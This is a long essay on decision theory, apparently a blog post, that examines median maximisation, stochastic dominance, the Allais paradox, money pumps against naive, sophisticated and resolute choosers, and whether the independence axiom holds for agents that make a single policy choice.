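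AlexMennen's other example was house insurance. If a house has a 1% chance of burning down, the median outcome has no fire. Insurance makes that outcome worse by the price of the premium, so the median maximiser won't pay anything for it. Armstrong said this was the seat-belt problem again, and that he would deal with it by looking at all the owner's financial decisions together.

This helps up to a point. Suppose that, apart from the risk of fire, the owner is equally likely to retire with any amount between £500,000 and £1,500,000, so the median is £1,000,000. A 1% chance of losing £100,000 in a fire lowers the median by £1,000, which equals the expected loss, so the owner would pay up to £1,000 for full insurance. A fire now affects the median because it can move the owner from just above the middle to just below it.

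But a 1% chance of losing £1,000,000 lowers the median by only about £5,050, although the expected loss is £10,000. A 1% chance of losing £10,000,000 also lowers it by about £5,050. Once a fire is bad enough to put the owner in the worse half of outcomes whatever else happens, a larger loss doesn't lower the median any further. AlexMennen had accepted that this kind of uncertainty makes the median more sensitive to unlikely events, but objected that the median still undervalues protection against very large losses. The calculation supports both sides, since the surrounding uncertainty corrects how the median values small losses but not how it values disasters.

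He also asked about a button that kills you with probability 0.49 and otherwise gives you £5. A median maximiser presses it if this is the only decision they will ever make. Another commenter defended the median by saying that it gives better results at least half the time. That would be a strange reason to press the button, and the claim isn't always true. Suppose X pays £1 with probability 0.51 and £10 otherwise, while Y pays £2 with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise. Y has the higher median, but if the two are independent, X pays more than Y about 74% of the time.

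Choosing whatever is more likely to do better is a different rule, and it can produce a preference cycle. Suppose a spinner is equally likely to land on each of three colours:

| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £3 | £1 | £2 |
| B | £2 | £3 | £1 |
| C | £1 | £2 | £3 |

The pattern is the same as in Kenneth May's example, with colours in place of criteria, so an agent that prefers whichever gamble is more likely to pay more has no maximal option. But the median maximiser can take any of the gambles, because each has a median of £2.

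### Is independence to blame?

The tie between a 49% chance of death and a 49% chance of a light injury violates independence. The agent prefers a light injury to death, so independence requires it to keep that preference when each is mixed with the same 51% chance of something else. AlexMennen thought that an agent that is indifferent between two such mixtures doesn't have much of a claim to prefer one outcome to the other. Armstrong disagreed, because the agent would still show the preference whenever the mixtures consisted almost entirely of those outcomes. He seems right that the agent has the preference, but it doesn't lead the agent to choose a 49% risk of light injury over a 49% risk of death.

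However, the tie also violates a much weaker condition. One lottery *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and a higher chance for some outcome. The light-injury policy dominates the policy that risks death, and A dominates A′. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) defines dominance by comparing the expected values of every increasing function of the outcomes. This is why agents that maximise expected utility can agree about dominance even if they have different attitudes to risk.

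An agent *respects* stochastic dominance if it always prefers the dominating lottery. If the agent's preferences are transitive and the lotteries have finitely many outcomes, this is equivalent to satisfying independence whenever A and B are sure outcomes. The agent may still violate independence when A and B are gambles.

Respecting dominance can bring an agent close to maximising expected value even without the rest of independence. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers an option that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Compared with doing nothing, it has a better chance of saving two lives but a worse chance of avoiding any loss, so neither option dominates. But if the agent is also very uncertain about how many lives will be saved or lost for unrelated reasons, the risky option can dominate once those lives are included in the total. *Stochastic Dominance Under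 Independent Noise* proves that for any finite set of gambles, some independent background risk would make every agent that respects dominance rank them by expected value.

The median maximiser never prefers a dominated lottery, but it can be indifferent between a lottery and one that dominates it. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) describes a repair that Charles Manski suggested in 1988. The agent compares the medians first, and if they are equal it compares another quantile, then another, until it finds a difference. If it checks enough quantiles, it respects dominance, so it prefers the light injury to death and A to A′. But the medians of A and B differ, as do those of A′ and B′, so it still prefers B to A and A′ to B′, which violates independence.

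This repair doesn't fix the other problems. Buying fire insurance doesn't dominate going without it, because the insured owner is worse off by the premium if there is no fire. The agent compares the medians first and refuses the insurance, however small the premium. It also still presses the button for £5. To avoid these problems, it needs a rule that gives some weight to bad outcomes even when the medians differ.

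Such a rule doesn't have to satisfy independence. Suppose an agent values a lottery at the average of the lower result from two independent draws. It values A at £10. B gives £20 on both draws with probability 0.36, so the agent values B at £7.20 and prefers A. When each is mixed half and half with a sure £20, the agent values the mixture containing A at £12.50 and the one containing B at £12.80, so its preference reverses, which violates independence. The rule still respects dominance, because a better chance of reaching any outcome on one draw also means a better chance of reaching it on both.

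This rule belongs to a family called dual utility theory. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) presents the theory as replacing independence with a similar axiom about quantile functions, which list a lottery's outcomes from worst to best.

The agent that uses the lower of two draws has none of the faults AlexMennen found. It respects dominance, so it prefers the light injury to death. If a £200,000 house has a 1% chance of being destroyed by fire, the chance of a fire in at least one of two draws is 1.99%, so the agent would pay up to £3,980 for insurance. It won't press the button unless it thinks death is hardly worse than missing out on £5, because at least one of the two draws is fatal about 74% of the time.

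It also satisfies both conditions in Armstrong's 2009 theorem, including the one the median maximiser fails, because the expected value of the lower of two draws can't exceed the mean. It refuses a single £1 bet, which it values at −52p, but values 100 such bets together at nearly £12.

The median maximiser's faults come from ignoring so much information about how good or bad the outcomes are, not from violating independence as such. Rostek describes the behaviour as picking a typical outcome and discarding the tails, and warns against using quantile rules where the spread of outcomes matters.

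This is hard to separate from what attracted Armstrong to the median. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (2020) reports a theorem that Chambers proved in 2009. If an agent gives each lottery a value that depends only on the order of the outcomes, and never values a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, then it must be using some quantile. So an agent that won't consider how much worse death is than a light injury must use a quantile, such as the median, or a rule that doesn't give each lottery a single value, like Manski's. Choosing a different quantile only changes which outcomes the agent overlooks. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains that the choice of quantile expresses such an agent's attitude to risk, and that a higher quantile means more willingness to take risks.

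In *Mean of quantiles* (2015), Armstrong suggested a compromise in which the agent averages the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. This uses the sizes of the outcomes as well as their order, but if the only uncertainty is a 1% chance of fire, the house is intact at all three quantiles, so insurance is still worth nothing to the agent. Averaging more quantiles would eventually include the fire. But a commenter showed that the result then approaches the ordinary mean, if there is one, and Armstrong noted that with enough quantiles the agent would pay Pascal's mugger after all.

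## The Allais choices made as one plan and made in steps

An agent that settles its whole policy at once can violate independence and still choose sensibly, as the agent that used the lower of two draws did. Problems arise when an agent with such preferences has to choose again partway through. The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953.

Suppose an agent prefers £1M for sure (A) to a 10/11 chance of £5M and otherwise nothing (B), but prefers a 10% chance of £5M (B′) to an 11% chance of £1M (A′). Many people share these preferences: they don't want to risk a certain fortune, but if they will probably get nothing anyway, they would rather try for the larger prize. But A′ and B′ are A and B, each mixed with an 89% chance of nothing. Since the agent prefers A to B, independence requires it to prefer A′ to B′.

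Leonard Savage at first had preferences of this kind himself but later decided they were a mistake. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) quotes a passage in which Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

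The same preferences follow from a simple rule in which the agent values a lottery at its average prize, but divides this by five if there is any chance of winning nothing. The agent then values A at £1M and B at about £909,000, and A′ at £22,000 and B′ at £100,000. The rule is crude, but it ranks all four lotteries without a cycle and respects stochastic dominance.

### Three ways through the tree

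Now suppose the agent doesn't choose between A′ and B′ directly. First there is a draw. With probability 0.89 the agent gets nothing, and that is the end of it. Otherwise it chooses between A and B. It has two plans:

| Plan for the later step | £5M | £1M | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the £1M | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Take the gamble | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The plans produce A′ and B′, so at the start the agent prefers the plan in which it gambles. But if it reaches the later step, it chooses between A and B, and it prefers the £1M. The prizes and probabilities at that step are the ones it expected when it planned, and it has learned only that it reached that step.

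A *naive* chooser picks the plan it likes best at each step and assumes it will carry that plan out. It plans to gamble, then changes its mind and takes the £1M. Unlike the myopic agent from the first section, it looks ahead to its later choices.

A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards. It predicts that it will take the £1M at the later step, so it knows from the start that it won't follow the plan to gamble. It also ends up with an 11% chance of £1M.

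A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan to gamble and carries it out. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, breaks this approach into four steps: list every plan, work out the lottery each one produces, choose the best lottery, and follow its plan throughout. The first three steps are the same as in a single policy choice. The fourth is harder, because the resolute chooser could still take the £1M.

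*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 blog post in favour of dropping the axiom, describes how a dealer can exploit the naive chooser with two small charges. Suppose the agent has a free ticket for A′. Before the draw, the dealer offers to swap it for a ticket for B′ at a price of £100, and the agent pays because it prefers B′. If the agent wins the draw, the dealer offers to swap the gamble for a sure £1M for another £100, and the agent pays again. It now has the £1M that its first ticket would have given it, minus £200.

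In this tree it makes the second payment only 11% of the time. The other 89% of the time, it gets nothing and has lost £100. Its average loss is £111, and it is worse off in every case than if it had kept its first ticket.

### What foresight costs

The sophisticated chooser refuses the dealer's first offer because it knows it would exchange the gamble back later. But Gustafsson describes a different money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* that works against this chooser. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for B′. If the draw is favourable, it can exchange the gamble for £1M at no charge. Before the draw, the dealer offers to cancel this right for £100.

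The agent predicts that if it keeps the right, it will use it and end up with A′. It prefers B′ minus £100 to A′, so it pays the £100 to give up the right. But it could have had B′ for free by turning down both offers.

| Chooser | No dealer | Starts with A′, may pay £100 for each exchange | Starts with B′, may pay £100 to cancel the later exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A′ | A′, minus £100 or £200 | A′ |
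| Sophisticated | A′ | A′ | B′, minus £100 |
| Resolute | B′ | B′, minus £100 | B′ |

The resolute chooser also pays £100 in the middle column, but it gets a ticket it prefers and couldn't have had for free.

The price of binding itself can be very high. If the agent divides average prizes by five, it will cancel the exchange to stop itself from taking the safe million, even if the dealer cuts its prize from £5M to £1.2M in return. It does so because a 10% chance of £1.2M is worth £120,000 on average, while an 11% chance of £1M is worth £110,000.

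The same conflict can arise in the opposite direction. In an example from Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010), someone draws a ball from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. If the number is above 11, the agent gets $1M whatever it does. Otherwise it can take $1M or a gamble that pays $5M on ten of the eleven balls. At the start the agent wants to take the $1M, because that guarantees it $1M whichever ball is drawn. But if the number is 11 or below, the guarantee no longer matters and it prefers the gamble. The agent can avoid the later choice by agreeing at the start to accept $900,000 if the number is 11 or below, and it does. If one of those balls is drawn, it gets $100,000 less than if it had kept to its plan of taking the $1M.

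This example uses Allais's original first choice, between a sure million and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Someone can prefer the sure million here without preferring A to B. If they prefer A to B, their plans conflict in the first tree, and if they prefer B to A, their plans conflict in Siniscalchi's tree.

Gustafsson also has a money pump that works on the original Allais preferences however the agent ranks A and B. In a version with prizes in pounds, a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the agent holds an 11% chance of £1M and can exchange it for a 10% chance of £5M. If it lands tails, the agent holds the lottery with three possible outcomes and can exchange it for a sure £1M. Each exchange costs £200, and the agent would accept either one. Before the toss, accepting both offers gives the agent a 5% chance of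 £5M, a 50% chance of £1M and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the fee. Refusing both gives it the same chances without the fee. A sophisticated chooser will therefore pay £100 before the toss to have the offers withdrawn.

In a similar case in the first section, an agent that considered only its current choice paid a fee for nothing. Foresight reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. An agent that makes a single policy choice can include both refusals in its policy.

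### Refusing free information

A sophisticated chooser may also pay to avoid learning something. Suppose the agent can choose between A′ and B′ now, or wait until someone tells it for free whether the draw was favourable. If it chooses now, it takes B′. If it waits and learns that the draw was favourable, it will take the £1M, so waiting gives it A′. Because it prefers B′ to A′, it would pay a small fee to choose now.

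An agent that maximises expected utility never has this problem, because at worst it can ignore the news and do what it would have done anyway, whereas the sophisticated chooser can't rely on itself to do that.

Siniscalchi says that people often call this behaviour paradoxical, but that the agent's preferences over whole decision trees explain it simply. The agent refuses to leave the choice until later because it expects to choose in a way it dislikes. If it had to commit to B′ before hearing the news, it would have no reason to avoid hearing it.

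The resolute chooser can safely learn the news, because it will gamble even if the news is good. An agent that makes a single policy choice can also learn it safely, because its policy already specifies what to do after any news it might receive.

### Hammond's two premises

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent that violates independence cannot avoid these conflicts if it meets two conditions. It carries out its plans, which economists call dynamic consistency, and at each step it considers only what is still possible, which they call consequentialism. The term here has nothing to do with the moral theory of the same name.

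Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and that it reaches a choice between them with probability p and gets C otherwise. If it reaches that choice, C is no longer possible, so by the second premise it takes A whatever C and p are. By the first premise, it must also have preferred the plan to take A at the start. That plan gives it pA + (1−p)C, while the plan to take B gives it pB + (1−p)C. So it prefers the first mixture to the second, as independence requires.

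The argument also assumes that the agent judges a plan only by the lottery it produces. Wakker reports that some economists reject this assumption in response to Hammond. Others accept that the agent won't always follow the plan it likes best, and recommend sophisticated choice. The most common response is to give up the second premise, which leads to resolute choice.

The second premise also fails for an agent that makes a single policy choice. The agent decides what to do at the later step while there is still an 89% chance of getting nothing, and it takes that chance into account. It satisfies the first premise trivially, because it never gets another chance to decide. So although Hammond's argument is valid, it doesn't show that such an agent must satisfy independence.

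Hammond's more recent version of the argument supports this reading. He considers how an agent behaves in every finite decision tree and asks when its pairwise preferences can explain all of that behaviour as avoiding predictable regret. He finds that they must, among other things, be complete and transitive and satisfy independence. But he begins with an agent that makes only one decision, and for that agent he requires only that each menu have at least one option that isn't regrettable, which doesn't imply independence.

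It doesn't imply transitivity either, because it doesn't link what is regrettable in a menu of three options to what is regrettable in a menu of two. Levy found the same gap in the argument about Mr. S. So Hammond's framework can rule out intransitive preferences or preferences that violate independence only when the agent makes more than one decision.

Dropping the second premise has odd effects on an agent that does choose again later. In an example of Wakker's, the agent has an even chance of reaching each of two menus. Both offer $40 for sure or an even chance of $100 or nothing. With realistic estimates of how people weigh gains and probabilities, the best plan is to take the $40 from either menu, which guarantees $40. If the first menu also offers an even chance of $112 or nothing, the best plan is to take this new gamble from the first menu and the $100 gamble from the second.

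A resolute chooser that reaches the second menu will therefore take $40 or gamble depending on what was on the other menu, which it can no longer reach. This looks strange if we consider only the second menu, but it makes more sense if the agent is choosing a whole policy, because what it does at one menu affects how risky its policy is at the other.

Wakker admits that resolute choice is hard to put into practice, since a decision can depend on everything that might have happened but didn't. He mentions the economist Mark Machina's suggestion that agents can ignore events from long ago if their influence has faded. An agent that chooses a single policy doesn't have to remember these events later, but only because it has to think of them all in advance.

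### Can an agent simply stick to its plan?

Edward McClennen, who suggested that Mr. S. could keep to a plan, defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The examples above show its practical advantage, since the resolute chooser gets B′ for free, while the sophisticated chooser either gets A′ or pays for B′. Some economists had thought that an agent would need a way to bind itself to do this, but Wakker reports that McClennen and Machina both argued that it wouldn't.

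Gustafsson replies that "sticking to a plan" could mean several things, and that none of them helps. On the most literal reading, the agent takes the gamble even though it prefers the £1M at that moment. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. Defenders answer that an agent that keeps its plans does better than one that doesn't. Gustafsson agrees that this is a good reason to adopt the plan. But by the later step the agent has already adopted it and is choosing only between the gamble and the £1M, and it prefers the £1M.

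Alternatively, the agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants the £1M. Gustafsson says that this accepts the conclusion of the money-pump argument, because if an agent must replace its preferences to avoid losing money, there was something wrong with the ones it had.

Adopting the plan might also make the agent unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can usually break the plans they make. He adds that if an agent can bind itself to a plan, the tree should include binding as an extra option. Homer's Odysseus, for example, could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were different options. Once binding is an option, someone can charge for it. If the charge is high enough, the agent won't pay, and it faces the original problem again.

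The agent might also care about keeping its plans, and so prefer keeping its plan and taking the gamble to breaking its plan and getting £1M. Gustafsson asks why the agent should care about a plan once the reasons for the plan no longer apply. Similarly, if the agent cares about avoiding money pumps for its own sake, one can reply that once it has lost the chance to keep something for free, that loss is a sunk cost. McClennen also suggested a second-order preference for steadfastness, but Gustafsson says that anything that motivates the agent this way should already count among its ordinary preferences.

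Finally, the agent might follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This rule doesn't require it to act against any preference, but it won't keep the agent to its plan here, because at the later step the agent prefers the £1M.

These objections are strong against an agent that still has to choose at the later step, but they matter less for a single policy choice. An agent whose one decision settles everything never has to choose the gamble over £1M when those are its only options. It chooses B′ over A′, as it prefers. As Gustafsson says about binding, this is a different decision problem from the original, so it doesn't show that the original is harmless. By his principle that there is no rational luck, the agent's preferences would still be irrational because they would lead to a bad outcome in some other situation, though that situation includes a second choice.

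### Thornley's objections

*On The Independence Axiom* accepts Hammond's argument but argues that agents should give up the second premise. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to derive from his other postulates before finding that consistent geometries could do without it. The post originally claimed that both resolute and sophisticated choosers avoid money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition of a money pump, sophisticated choosers don't always avoid them. The author agreed and added a note saying that only resolute choice avoids the problem.

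Thornley also questioned the post's claim that several theories of choice support dropping independence, because some of them, such as prospect theory, describe how people choose rather than how they should. The author replied that what mattered was that so many separate research programmes had relaxed the same axiom. This doesn't answer the objection, because if people often violate independence, any accurate description of them has to allow it, whether or not they are making a mistake. Thornley did mention one philosopher, Lara Buchak, who defends a theory that relaxes independence as an account of how people should choose.

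He also said that the post hadn't dealt with Gustafsson's criticism that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. The author replied with an example from ergodicity economics, which evaluates bets by how fast they make one person's wealth grow over time. The author argued that an agent that cares about long-run growth has the same preference at every step. That preference was always about the whole course of events, so the agent neither changes it nor acts against it.

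Other commenters doubted that this agent violates independence. One pointed out that when gains and losses multiply wealth, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth, and so satisfies independence. The author answered that the two kinds of agent choose differently when gains and losses are added to wealth, because the growth-maximising agent then ignores risk. The commenter replied that the logarithmic agent also nearly ignores risk when the bets are small compared with its wealth, and that ignoring risk on large bets could ruin the growth-maximising agent. Another commenter noted that sticking to a plan proves little, since agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans.

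The author's answer doesn't need ergodicity economics, though. The Allais agent could also say that its preferences are about whole plans. At the later step, it would still prefer gambling to taking the £1M, because gambling is part of a plan that gave it a 10% chance of £5M, so it wouldn't have to act against its preferences. But this requires it to care about an 89% chance of getting nothing after that outcome has been ruled out. Gustafsson denies that this is rational, and the author thinks it is. They disagree about Hammond's second premise, so the author's answer can't convince anyone who already accepts that premise.

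Thornley's remaining objection was that the Allais preferences, A over B and B′ over A′, might not violate independence. Someone who turns down a sure £1M and then wins nothing may be bitterly disappointed, and winning nothing with that disappointment is a different outcome from simply winning nothing. The author replied that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no choice could ever count as a violation.

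The tree helps separate these cases. If disappointment explains the agent's preferences, the agent will expect to be disappointed if it gambles at the later step and loses. It might then plan from the start to take the £1M, even though it would choose B′ over A′ if there were no later step. Its plan and its later choice would then agree. They conflict only if the outcomes are the same for the agent whether it chooses in one step or two. One commenter suggested testing this by giving the prize to a charity and never telling the chooser how much it received. Another said they would still make the Allais choices in that case, but thought this might be because the charity they had in mind needed the first million so badly.

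The author defended the Allais choices by arguing that an agent should take more risk when the rest of the lottery gives it a large safety net. A different commenter noticed that people making Allais's original choices do the opposite, playing safe when the other 89% of the lottery gives them a million and taking the risk when it gives them nothing. The author's other explanation, that certainty itself has value, fits the choices better.

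### Giving up ordering instead

The same year Hammond published his argument, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld reached what looks like the opposite of the claim about single choices. In *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, Seidenfeld (1988) considered which of the two axioms to relax to accommodate choices like Allais's. According to the *Editors' Note* that accompanied the discussion in the journal, he argued that giving up independence makes an agent's sequential choices incoherent, while at least one way of giving up ordering, proposed by Isaac Levi, doesn't.

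Ordering requires more than the absence of cycles. It combines completeness with transitivity, though the editors mention only completeness. An agent that can't compare an apple with an orange therefore violates ordering, but it can still have a maximal option, as the second section showed. So Seidenfeld's verdict doesn't conflict with the claim that cycles cause trouble in a single choice.

Rabinowicz explains in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* that Seidenfeld's argument depends on a substitution principle. Under this principle, if an agent is indifferent between two things it could get at a later step, replacing one with the other shouldn't change whether a plan is acceptable.

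The agent that divides average prizes by five violates this principle. At the later step, it is indifferent between the gamble and about £909,000. At the start, it values the plan to gamble at £100,000 and the plan to take the £1M at £22,000. If we replace the gamble with £909,000, the agent values the first plan at only £20,000. The replacement reverses the agent's ranking of the two plans, even though the agent would be indifferent to it at the later step.

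One could object that the principle assumes what it is meant to prove, because someone who rejects independence already denies that two equally good things must remain equally good when mixed with something else. Rabinowicz reports that Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the principle to meet this objection, but disputes the proof. In any case, a resolute chooser has a reason to reject the principle, since such an agent doesn't evaluate the later step on its own.

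In the journal's replies, McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, defended giving up independence and keeping ordering, while Hammond opposed weakening either. Hammond's more recent paper counts an agent as indifferent between two options if it would take either, so it can't distinguish indifference from being unable to compare them. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises Hammond's argument and replaces it with one based on sure losses, but returns to Seidenfeld's argument for readers who don't think such losses matter.

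Gustafsson would reject Seidenfeld's contrast, because he thinks money pumps work against incomplete preferences too. Suppose someone can't compare an apple with an orange, and a penny's difference in price doesn't give her a preference. She might swap her apple for an orange, then pay a penny to swap the orange back for the same apple. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with the apple she started with and a penny less.

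She can avoid this by following her plan unless she prefers not to, the weak form of resolve that didn't help the Allais agent. If she plans to keep the apple, or to swap it once and stop, she can follow the plan without ever acting against a preference. Gustafsson objects that it wouldn't be irrational for her to break her plan, since she doesn't prefer following it. That may be true, but she can follow it without any of the difficulties he raises for stronger forms of resolve. This gives some support to Seidenfeld's contrast when there are several steps, since the Allais agent has to turn down a million pounds that it wants, while she only has to stop swapping fruit.

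## A parent who prefers to toss a coin

The Allais agent gets into trouble only when it has to choose again, which an agent that makes a single policy choice never has to do. But some defenders of independence think the axiom applies even to a single isolated choice. The usual test case comes from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). A parent has a son, a daughter and one gift that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either one outright.

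To see why this violates independence, call the fair toss T, and let L be a lottery that gives the gift to the son with probability 3/4 and to the daughter otherwise. The parent prefers T to giving the gift to the son. Mixing each of these half and half with T produces T and L, so independence requires her to prefer T to L. She also prefers T to giving the gift to the daughter. Mixing each of these half and half with a gift to the son produces L and T, so independence also requires her to prefer L to T, which is incompatible with preferring T to L.

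This proof doesn't use her indifference between the children, so a parent who slightly favours her daughter but prefers the toss to either direct gift also violates independence. Expected utility theory rules out this preference because the toss's utility is the average of the two gifts' utilities, and an average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged.

The parent has no difficulty choosing. If she can give to her son, give to her daughter or toss a coin, the toss is maximal. If she has no coin, both direct gifts are maximal and she can make either.

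### Paying a penny for the toss

Her preference is still odd, even in a single choice. Suppose the toss costs a penny, and she thinks it worth the price. Whichever child the coin favours, she ends up a penny poorer. Since she doesn't mind which child has the gift, she likes either result less than giving it to the son for free, yet she is willing to pay for the toss.

The free gift to the son stochastically dominates the toss that costs a penny, and even the median maximiser never prefers a dominated lottery.

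Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, states a condition called Coherence, which the parent violates. If two lotteries have the same probabilities, and each outcome of one is exactly as good as the matching outcome of the other, Coherence requires the agent to be indifferent between them. A "toss" that gives the gift to the son on both heads and tails matches the fair toss in this way, yet the parent prefers the fair one. The Allais choices don't violate Coherence, because they involve only money and no two different sums are equally good. So the parent violates independence in a different way from the Allais agent, and an argument that excuses one may not excuse the other.

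### Branches that never meet

Paul Samuelson gave the best-known argument that independence is reasonable within a single choice. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) describes him as a severe critic of expected utility theory in 1950 and a resolute supporter by 1952. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), which draws on Moscati's article, says that Samuelson had regarded the theory as a simple approximation and had easily rebutted several of its supporters' arguments. One of these inferred the shape of people's utility for money from their buying both insurance and lottery tickets, and Samuelson answered that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

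Savage finally persuaded him in a 1950 letter, writing that if one action never turns out worse than another, and in some possible event turns out better, then "any sane preferer" would prefer the first. The parent can prefer a free toss without violating this principle, because neither the toss nor a direct gift ever turns out better than the other. She violates it if she pays a penny for the toss.

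In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, Samuelson (1952) defended the axiom by pointing out that a coin comes up heads or tails, never both. In Selden's account of the argument, if two lottery tickets are equally good, there is no reason for combining each with the same third ticket to "contaminate" the choice between them.

Milk may be worth more to someone who also has tea, because she can drink them together. But a lottery that gives her tea on heads and milk on tails never gives her both, so the milk can't improve the tea. HET Website's *The Early Debates* likewise says that prizes that exclude one another can't be complements, but that the axiom still allows goods to interact when a single outcome contains several of them.

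This seems right about tea and milk, but McClennen replied that it rules out only one reason for things to affect each other's value. The parent seems to have another. The toss is fair because each child might get the gift, which is true of the whole lottery but not of the heads or tails branch alone. *On The Independence Axiom*, the blog post discussed in the previous section, defends the Allais choices in a similar way, arguing that a reasonable agent considers all its possible outcomes together. The reply is more convincing for the parent than for the Allais choices, because it is much easier to say how a chance of winning affects a child's complaint about losing than how an 89% chance of nothing affects the value of a million pounds.

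A supporter of Samuelson might say that once the coin has landed, one child has the gift and the other has nothing, just as if there had been no toss. The losing child could then ask for another toss, since his mother has admitted that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the gift outright. In Machina's story she refuses, because he has had his chance. Machina holds that a risk someone has borne is gone in the sense that they have consumed it, but that it can still matter to what they should do next. This rejects the second premise of Hammond's argument, that an agent should consider only what is still possible. A parent who makes a single policy choice doesn't need Machina's reply, because she decides beforehand what she will do after heads and after tails.

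### Choosing a complete lookup table

Another defence of independence is meant to hold even if the agent makes only one decision. A perfect reasoner could write each possible policy as a lookup table and choose once among the tables, so no defence based on later trades can apply to it. According to this defence, if the agent wants to steer the world in a consistent direction, its choice of table must still satisfy independence.

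The argument for independence is an analogy with evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient may have an infection and orders a test. If a positive result would make her more confident, a negative one must make her less confident, because if she knew that either result would make her more confident, she should be more confident already. Independence applies the same idea to options. If an agent will learn one of two things, and one would make an option more attractive while the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should already find the option more attractive.

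For example, suppose a player can bet on heads or tails. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is also a 3% chance that the organiser has been called away, in which case the player gets a book whatever the bet was. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and the bet makes no difference if it doesn't, so it would be strange to switch to tails because of the book.

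The parent's preference looks equally strange. She prefers the toss to a gift to either child, but she knows that the toss will lead to a gift to one of them. She is like a doctor who is 60% sure that a patient is ill but knows that she will be 50% sure after any test result.

But the doctor's mistake is easier to prove. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible result, the laws of probability guarantee that

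P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

The matching equation for the parent would be

value of toss = ½ × value of gift to son + ½ × value of gift to daughter.

This equation for the toss follows from expected utility theory but not from probability theory alone, so someone who doubts independence will doubt the equation too. The analogy shows why the axiom appeals to people who already think of value as something to average, but it gives the parent no separate reason to think of value that way.

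One commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was already about one-shot decisions. Another concluded that anyone who thinks isolating a decision removes the motivation for independence has misunderstood that motivation. Machina likewise describes the theory as one in which the agent makes every decision irrevocably before it learns anything, as it does when it chooses a single policy.

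According to the HET Website, von Neumann and Morgenstern's original 1944 theory contained no explicit independence axiom, and Jacob Marschak and Samuelson each added one in the early 1950s. Whatever the axiom's origin, knowing that it applies to isolated decisions doesn't explain why an agent should obey it there. Armstrong gave two motivations for independence, which were avoiding money pumps and ignoring information that doesn't matter. He thought the first was much more important. Only the second applies to an agent that chooses once, and the parent can reply that the chance her other child had does matter.

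### Putting the toss into the outcome

Someone who wants to keep both independence and the parent's preference can say that we described the outcomes badly. "The son gets the gift because his mother chose him" and "the son gets the gift because he won a fair toss" are different outcomes. If the parent gives either child's gift a utility of 10 when she chooses the child and 12 when the coin does, the toss has an expected utility of 12 and each direct gift has 10. She then maximises expected utility by preferring the toss, which explains why she will pay a penny for it.

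There is generally nothing suspicious about distinguishing outcomes by how they come about. Someone who wouldn't steal £100 but would accept it as a present distinguishes two ways of being £100 richer, and nobody thinks this violates independence. Distinguishing outcomes this way also helps explain why the preference for tossing a coin seems to arise only when the choice affects people. A shell collector who has room for one more shell and no preference between two has no reason to toss a coin, because picking one isn't unfair to the other.

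However, it isn't obvious which feature to add. Suppose the parent could instead ask the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which child behaved better, and thinks either answer equally likely. This lottery has the same probabilities as the coin toss. If she still prefers the coin, she violates what *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls the reduction principle, on which preferences between uncertain acts depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes. The paper suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage about independence could be refocused on this principle and on transitivity.

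The parent who rejects the teacher can't explain her preference just by giving up independence, because she isn't indifferent between two identical lotteries. She must either describe the outcomes more finely or stop ranking policies by the lotteries they produce. A parent who is happy with either method avoids this problem, but she then seems to value her own ignorance of which child will win, and it is odd to call that fairness.

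A more serious objection, which also came up in the discussion of the Allais choices, is that redescribing the outcomes can make any preferences satisfy independence. Independence compares lotteries that share a component. If each outcome's description includes the whole lottery it came from, two different lotteries never share an outcome, so no preferences can violate the axiom.

One way to limit this is to allow only differences in what actually happens. Whether the money was stolen is such a difference, and so is whether the mother tossed a coin. But whether his sister could have won is a difference in what might have happened, and that seems to be what matters to the mother. If she learned that the coin had heads on both sides, she would probably think the toss worthless, even though it looked the same to everyone in the room.

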